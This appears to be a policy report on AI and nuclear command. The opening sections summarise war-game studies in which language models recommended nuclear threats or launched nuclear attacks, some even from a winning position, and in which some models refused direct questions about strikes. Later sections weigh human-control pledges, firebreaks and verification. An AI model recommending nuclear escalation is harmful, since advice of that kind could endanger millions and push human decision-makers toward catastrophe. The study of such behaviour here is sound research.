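Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers. None of the eight models recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. GLM-4.7 chose a threat or an attack most often (23 per cent) and ERNIE 4.5 least often (8 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended an attack.

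The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. In otherwise identical situations, the models together chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. This may reflect real differences in policy. For example, a quarter of the China answers that the researchers read closely mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It could also reflect prejudice in the training data, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

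Touchent told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, the model's country was certain to win without a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched one in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But when its country was losing, Opus 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 90 per cent of runs.

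Translating the prompt into Japanese reduced Sonnet 4.6's attack rate in the already winning position from 40 per cent to zero. To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction about which language to reason in. Sonnet 4.6 attacked in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral cost of an attack, which the prompt did not mention. But telling the model to write out its analysis in English, the language it was already using, raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An instruction seemingly unrelated to nuclear policy can therefore change the attack rate more than the choice of country does.

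### Why do the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts.

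Touchent's Japanese results fit this explanation, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses far more on their victims. But training texts don't explain the differences between models well. All the large developers train on much of the same public writing, but Opus 4.6 never attacked from a winning position, while GPT-5.2 did so in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language tested. The later stages of training, in which developers reward some answers over others, are a more likely cause. Payne suspects that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of defeat could overcome its reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis almost backwards, as training that makes models keen to escalate.

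A different explanation is that the models are pursuing the goal they have been given. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the AI players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. The crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

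League and Dawson do not name their model, ran each version only a few times, and acknowledge that free-form moves may have affected the result as much as the missing goals did. Their result is still consistent with the larger studies. Models rarely recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues only described a crisis, and often chose it when Touchent told them to win. Payne's rules also penalize restraint. The side that does less loses territory, so a player who chose one of the eight concessions on his list would normally lose ground.

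The goal does not explain all the results, however. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4 for GPT-5.2. The added sentences had no clear effect on five of the eight models.

Payne also considers whether the models lack the taboo that has helped prevent nuclear use since 1945. The models rarely expressed horror at using tactical weapons, perhaps because they feel no fear, although they mostly stopped short of destroying cities. Jensen and colleagues found a low rate of nuclear use, which suggests that the models have learned something like the taboo, but that it is easily overcome. Payne points out that human restraint might also be weaker than it looks, since no nuclear crisis has yet pushed leaders far enough to test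 it.

Goals and rules seem to explain more of the high rates than any fixed tendency to escalate. League and Dawson propose testing this directly by running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks from a list. The test would cost little compared with most AI research and would settle much of the argument, at least for that model.

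### From a game to a real crisis

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that these experiments are hypothetical because no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. No state is known to have given a language model that authority. The objection is a good reply to headlines about bloodthirsty AI, but a weaker one to concerns about AI advising the people who decide. Militaries already use AI for planning and intelligence, and Shanahan warns that language models in ordinary military systems, even far from the nuclear command network, could shape what leaders believe.

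Policy analysts use such simulations too. In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026) published a study of nuclear policy towards China that used GPT-5.1 to simulate several futures, including an American nuclear first strike and a Chinese attack on Guam. Readers of such a study should know whether another model or a different prompt would have given a different answer.

Making models choose from a fixed list of responses is a problem, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with a "none of the above" option. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose it in only 12 of 64 answers. They chose it more often on arms control, where all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed cooperation with conditions. A fixed list can therefore make a model look less cooperative than it would be if it could bargain.

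Critics can also say that the models are just playing a game. Touchent used a board game partly because some models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A president who asked directly might get the same refusal. But military planners hold war games, so the fictional setting is quite realistic for that use.

The fairest comparison for the models is with human players in a war game, who also have nothing real at stake. Of these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison directly. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* says that AI simulations and exercises with people both suggested that leaders are most likely to use nuclear weapons first when they are losing a war, not when their country is collapsing. In those simulations, nuclear use usually stayed limited and many wars ended in stalemate. This is mildly encouraging,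 although the models could agree with people because they learned from human writing.

Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models are evidence of how models behave, not of how people would behave in a crisis. That is true of the evidence so far. League and Dawson answer that people and machines may increasingly make decisions together, which would make the machines' behavior worth studying for its own sake.

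The most useful finding for anyone who takes advice from these models is that their answers are unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of the crisis questions, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on only 25 per cent. On 42 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. Two officers could therefore put the same question to the same model and receive opposite advice, each with a fluent explanation. Repeating the question would reveal the inconsistency, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models, also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

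## Promises and rules to keep nuclear decisions in human hands

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Britain, China, France and the United States have made this promise, but Russia is not known to have done so. None of these international promises is legally binding, and they cover different steps between the first sign of an attack and the explosion. Poseidon is a good test of their wording because Russia's president could personally order its launch, after which the torpedo would act alone for days.

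### What four governments have promised

In June 2022 Britain's defence ministry promised to maintain "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. The next month, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

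The word "informing" makes this promise fairly broad. A report of incoming missiles informs a decision to retaliate, so the promise extends to early warning. But each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical".

Shanahan points out that the 2022 paper does not mention AI. But the three governments have since repeated its promise in almost the same words in a joint statement to the United Nations about a resolution on AI (France's *Explanation of vote*, 2025). The Trump administration has therefore endorsed the promise as well.

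In an October 2022 review of its nuclear policy, the United States also promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. If Russia had made this promise, it might have trouble keeping the "terminate" part, because its president could not stop a torpedo that was unable to receive orders. By "terminate", the American officials who wrote the review probably meant ending a nuclear war, since the United States cannot recall its missiles in flight either. A later administration can replace such a review whenever it likes.

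An attempt to bring in more countries failed. In 2023 the State Department drafted a declaration on the responsible military use of AI for other governments to join. According to Shanahan, the original draft contained the promise about nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

China made its promise on 16 November 2024, when President Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Peru and they agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much narrower than the 2022 wording. It would allow a machine to detect an attack, judge that it was real and draft the possible responses, as long as a president chose one, even with only two minutes to do so. The agreement was still valuable because it involved China, which says very little about how it commands its nuclear forces.

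### American law

In December 2024 Congress included a similar principle in its annual defence authorisation act. One section makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Because it mentions weapons, the act comes closer than the other commitments to addressing how a weapon behaves after launch.

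The section is law, but it only states a policy. It sets no penalty and does not stop the Pentagon from paying for a system that would violate that policy. A White House framework from October 2024 was stricter because it forbade government agencies from using AI to remove the human from these decisions. But a president can withdraw such a framework without Congress's approval.

A bill that Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House of Representatives introduced in April 2023 would have been harder to evade. It would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for a launch, without meaningful human control. Officials who knowingly violate such a spending ban can face prosecution. The bill expired in January 2025 without a vote on passage. It would still have allowed a weapon like Poseidon, provided that a person chose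 the target port and ordered the launch.

### The vote on Mexico's resolution

In 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

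Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

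Britain, France and the United States said the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Australia voted for the resolution but also wanted more about the opportunities, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but its delegate complained that the text did not consider what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow because it covered only command systems.

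The Western objection is weaker than it sounds, because the resolution does not forbid AI in nuclear command. A government could use machine learning to filter out false alarms and still comply, as long as people stayed in control. The three governments' own 2022 promise is at least as demanding. RSIS suggests a better explanation for their opposition. The nuclear powers, it argues, did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about how they should behave. American policy had also changed. Klare notes that the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI that autumn, saying it could lead to a "global governance regime". It had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

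### Russia's reasons

Russia explained its vote on 30 October 2025, the day after Putin announced the Poseidon test. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature". He argued that countries had not agreed on what artificial intelligence or human control meant, so any commitment could be interpreted in many ways. He also said that separating AI from the wider subject of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that the discussion should take place mainly among nuclear-armed states.

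A rule against "AI" in nuclear systems would need to define the term. Warning satellites, for example, have filtered their data automatically since the 1970s, and such a rule might or might not cover them. But governments can promise that only a person will order a nuclear launch without defining artificial intelligence. Russia could make that promise now. It may already follow the principle, since the commander of its missile forces has reportedly described the launch system as automated but not automatic.

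Letting the nuclear powers talk among themselves also has some merit, because they would have to reveal sensitive details. Biden and Xi reached their understanding through such talks. However, Russia's argument would be more persuasive if it had proposed talks of this kind about Poseidon. Four days after the Russian statement, the American delegate told the same committee that Poseidon and the Burevestnik missile were "novel and destabilizing" weapons.

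### What happened in 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It was the third in a row to fail. These conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others accept. The 2026 conference left no agreed wording on AI.

In June, the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI, an informal exchange of views (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). India had abstained on Mexico's resolution, but in October it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, 2026, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*). The Assembly had put the subject on its agenda again, but it is unclear whether that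 session produced a second resolution.

On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that they warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command and communications. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The treaty binds its members, none of which has nuclear weapons.

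### Would these promises restrain Poseidon?

Suppose Russia had accepted every commitment in the table, and its president then ordered a Poseidon attack on a port. The torpedo would travel for four days without contact.

| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force | Would Russia have kept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy, June 2022 | The weapons, at all times | National policy | No, if read literally |
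| British, French and American paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision | Political promise | Unclear |
| American policy review, October 2022 | The same, for starting or ending nuclear use | National policy | Perhaps not, if nobody could recall the torpedo |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Yes |
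| American defence act, December 2024 | Safeguards in weapons, messages and the carrying out of orders | Statute without a penalty | Probably |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | NC3 systems | Recommendation | Probably |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Yes |

Poseidon would clearly break only the British promise, and only if that promise requires human control after launch. Britain cannot mean that, because nobody can control its own Trident missiles for about half an hour after launch. Similarly, if steering a weapon counts as "executing" a decision, every ballistic missile breaks the promise in the joint paper, so the three governments presumably mean the steps up to launch.

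A commitment that restrained Poseidon would therefore have to cover what happens after launch. For example, nuclear powers could agree that leaders must be able to recall any nuclear weapon that takes more than six hours to reach its target. This limit would exempt ballistic missiles and American air-launched cruise missiles, which can fly for about three hours and cannot be recalled. Russia would reasonably object that an enemy could jam or imitate the recall signal. But a government that could not meet the rule could still keep the weapon in port.

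Talks on autonomous weapons, another possible place for such a rule, ended in November 2026 with no binding rules and a pledge to continue for up to two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted regulation, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, and that campaigners mainly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks. Even a strong treaty might not cover Poseidon, because the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement, and a torpedo sent to the coordinates of a port does not select its target. A torpedo that searched for an aircraft carrier would be much more likely to fall under the definition.

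### Did arms control ever cover Poseidon?

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, did not cover Poseidon. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon is a nuclear torpedo, so neither it nor its warhead would have counted toward these limits.

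The negotiators had expected that new weapons might appear. Article V of the treaty let either side raise the question if it believed that "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, and the two sides would then discuss the weapon in a joint commission. But the article did not require them to agree, and the weapon's owner did not have to delay deployment while they talked.

American officials thought Poseidon was a new kind of strategic arm and should be discussed. Russian diplomats accepted that the treaty would cover the Sarmat missile and the Avangard glider, which fit its existing categories, but said Poseidon did not fit them. Both positions are defensible, because Poseidon is strategic in its range and purpose, but the treaty limited only the types it defined, and adding another would have required Russia's consent.

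The United States had itself wanted the clause to be narrow. When the Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, it recorded its understanding that future long-range weapons without nuclear warheads would not count as new kinds of strategic arms unless they met the treaty's existing definitions. It wanted to protect American plans for conventional weapons that could strike anywhere in the world. Putin has said that Poseidon can carry a conventional warhead, so Russia could have made the same argument for Poseidon.

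The argument was never settled. The joint commission last met in October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, before Russia had deployed a single Poseidon. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the Trump administration then promised a new era of arms control with more countries but had not engaged constructively with Russia or China.

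Counting Poseidon under New START would have constrained Russia only slightly. The 24 torpedoes that four submarines could carry would have used 1.5 per cent of its 1,550-warhead limit, and Russia could have made room for them by removing one warhead from each of 24 missiles. The treaty would not have restricted the torpedo's autonomy, because it limited how many weapons each side had, not how they received orders or what they did after launch.

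An older and less famous agreement comes closer. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, and to notify each other at once of any such incident that could cause a nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement is binding and has no end date. If a Poseidon left its submarine by mistake, Russia would have to warn the United States and try to stop the torpedo, but it could stop it only if the torpedo can receive orders.

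### Fail-safe reviews and risk assessments

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. A government can adopt some of these safeguards without an agreement.

In a fail-safe review, a government asks independent experts with access to secret information to look for ways its nuclear weapons could go off or be launched by mistake. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Afterward, the navy installed coded locks on its missile submarines. Congress ordered a new review in 2021, and former officials at the Nuclear Threat Initiative have urged every nuclear power to conduct its own review.

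Such a review would be especially useful for Poseidon. Russian experts could ask what the torpedo does if it runs aground, loses track of its position or receives contradictory orders, and could insist on changes without telling anyone abroad. Secrecy would make the review easier for Russia to accept but less useful, because other governments would not know what the experts had found or whether anyone had listened to them.

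Risk assessments apply the same idea to individual programs. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a standard framework for assessing AI before it enters nuclear command. Shanahan wants the assessments to include ordinary intelligence and planning systems too. He also wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and a president who knew a language model had drafted a summary could at least ask to hear from the officer who had seen the data. But disclosure will soon be of little use if AI contributes to nearly every document, as seems increasingly likely.

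Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The reports could reveal careless practices, but they could also show an enemy which systems to attack. Governments would probably publish only their procedures, as Mexico's resolution asks.

### Firebreaks

Kimball also suggests that nuclear powers hold technical talks about automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A simple firebreak might be a one-way link that lets a conventional planning system receive warning data but physically prevents it from sending anything to the nuclear forces. Another might hold back an alert until a person had checked it against data from a second type of sensor.

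A physical break is better than a software one because engineers can test it more thoroughly and even a sophisticated program cannot override it. But any firebreak can also stop a valid order. If the second sensor has been destroyed, a strict rule would block a correct warning, and an enemy who knew the rule would attack that sensor first. Firebreaks therefore suit countries that can safely wait, particularly those with submarines at sea.

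A firebreak in Moscow would not stop a Poseidon torpedo already in the Pacific. The torpedo would need its own firebreak, such as halting at sea until it received a second order. But Russia might well refuse to make a second-strike weapon depend on Russian transmitters surviving a first strike.

### Keeping AI out of certain jobs

Governments could ban AI from only the most dangerous jobs. Ordering a launch is an obvious candidate, and few people defend leaving that to a machine. Changing missiles' targets during a strike and recommending a nuclear response to a president are harder cases, because some officials would like software to do them.

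A ban that mentions only AI would have a serious loophole. A system like Perimeter needs no machine learning, so a state could build a fully automatic dead hand and truthfully say it contained no AI. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation does not mention AI. The ban should therefore be based on a system's function, for example by requiring a living person to approve each launch order after an attack, whatever software is involved. This would also avoid most of the argument over definitions that Russia raised.

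The main objection to bans is that they may prevent improvements in safety. If machine learning could reduce false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, a country that banned it from early warning would have nine more false alarms each decade, and officers would have to catch every one. Officers who see an alarm only once in ten years may be much more inclined to believe it, which would reduce the benefit somewhat. Even so, banning a well-tested program that helps people reject false alarms would be a mistake. A narrower rule could let AI sort the data but forbid anyone from declaring that an attack is under way based on its output alone.

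### More time to decide

Some of the most useful reforms have little to do with AI. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. For decades, India has sponsored UN resolutions in favour of taking nuclear weapons off high alert. A president who did not have to respond within minutes could wait for data from a second radar, telephone the other side and ask what a computer's conclusion was based on.

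Taking weapons off alert leaves missiles in silos exposed and could also make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides store their warheads apart from their missiles and one starts putting them back together, the other will want to finish first, and each may see the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. Governments can reduce this danger by keeping the missiles ready but planning not to fire them on warning of an attack, although outsiders cannot see that the plan has changed.

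Russia could start with Poseidon and promise not to fire it until people had confirmed nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Poseidon is too slow to need a quick launch, so Russia would give up very little by making this promise. However, the promise would not prevent an accidental launch from the seabed.

### Counting warheads and checking software

Software is much harder to verify than warheads, which is a problem for all these agreements. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. Suppose Russia had 24 Poseidons and had fitted four with a forbidden device that inspectors could recognise. If inspectors examined six torpedoes at random, they would have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one with the device. A government planning to cheat would have to take that chance seriously.

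The same calculation is almost useless for a forbidden program, which technicians could remove before the inspectors arrived and reload after they left. Russia would also refuse to show its code, because the code would help the United States find ways to hack the torpedo. Even with complete access, inspectors could not be sure how a large machine-learning model would behave in a war.

The two countries made an agreement of this kind in January 1994, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. The United States set its missiles to targets in the open ocean, so an accidental launch would probably have killed nobody. But crews could restore the old targets very quickly, and neither government could check the other's computers. The agreement still made some accidents less dangerous, which shows that an unverifiable promise can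 be worth having if the country that makes it also benefits from keeping it.

Cryptography could help a little. A state could give its rival a short digital fingerprint of a program without revealing the program, and inspectors could later confirm that a particular computer was running the same version. However, they could not be sure that no other computer was connected to the launchers, or that the original program was safe.

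Verifying the equipment around the software may be more practical than verifying the software itself. Inspectors could confirm that a launch console needs two people to turn separate keys, or that no cable connects it to a planning network. Russia could also demonstrate in a test that Poseidon stops when it receives a coded signal. This would prove that recall was possible, but Russia could still disable the receiver before a war.

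The number of torpedoes is much easier to check. The United States can already count the submarines that carry Poseidon by satellite, as it counted Soviet missile submarines in the 1970s, and inspectors could count the launch tubes. A future treaty could limit the torpedoes to those submarines and ban keeping them in containers on the seabed, including in Russia's coastal waters, where the existing seabed treaty does not apply. Hidden containers would be hard to find in those waters, but every torpedo that Russia declared would at least be in a crew's charge until it was launched.
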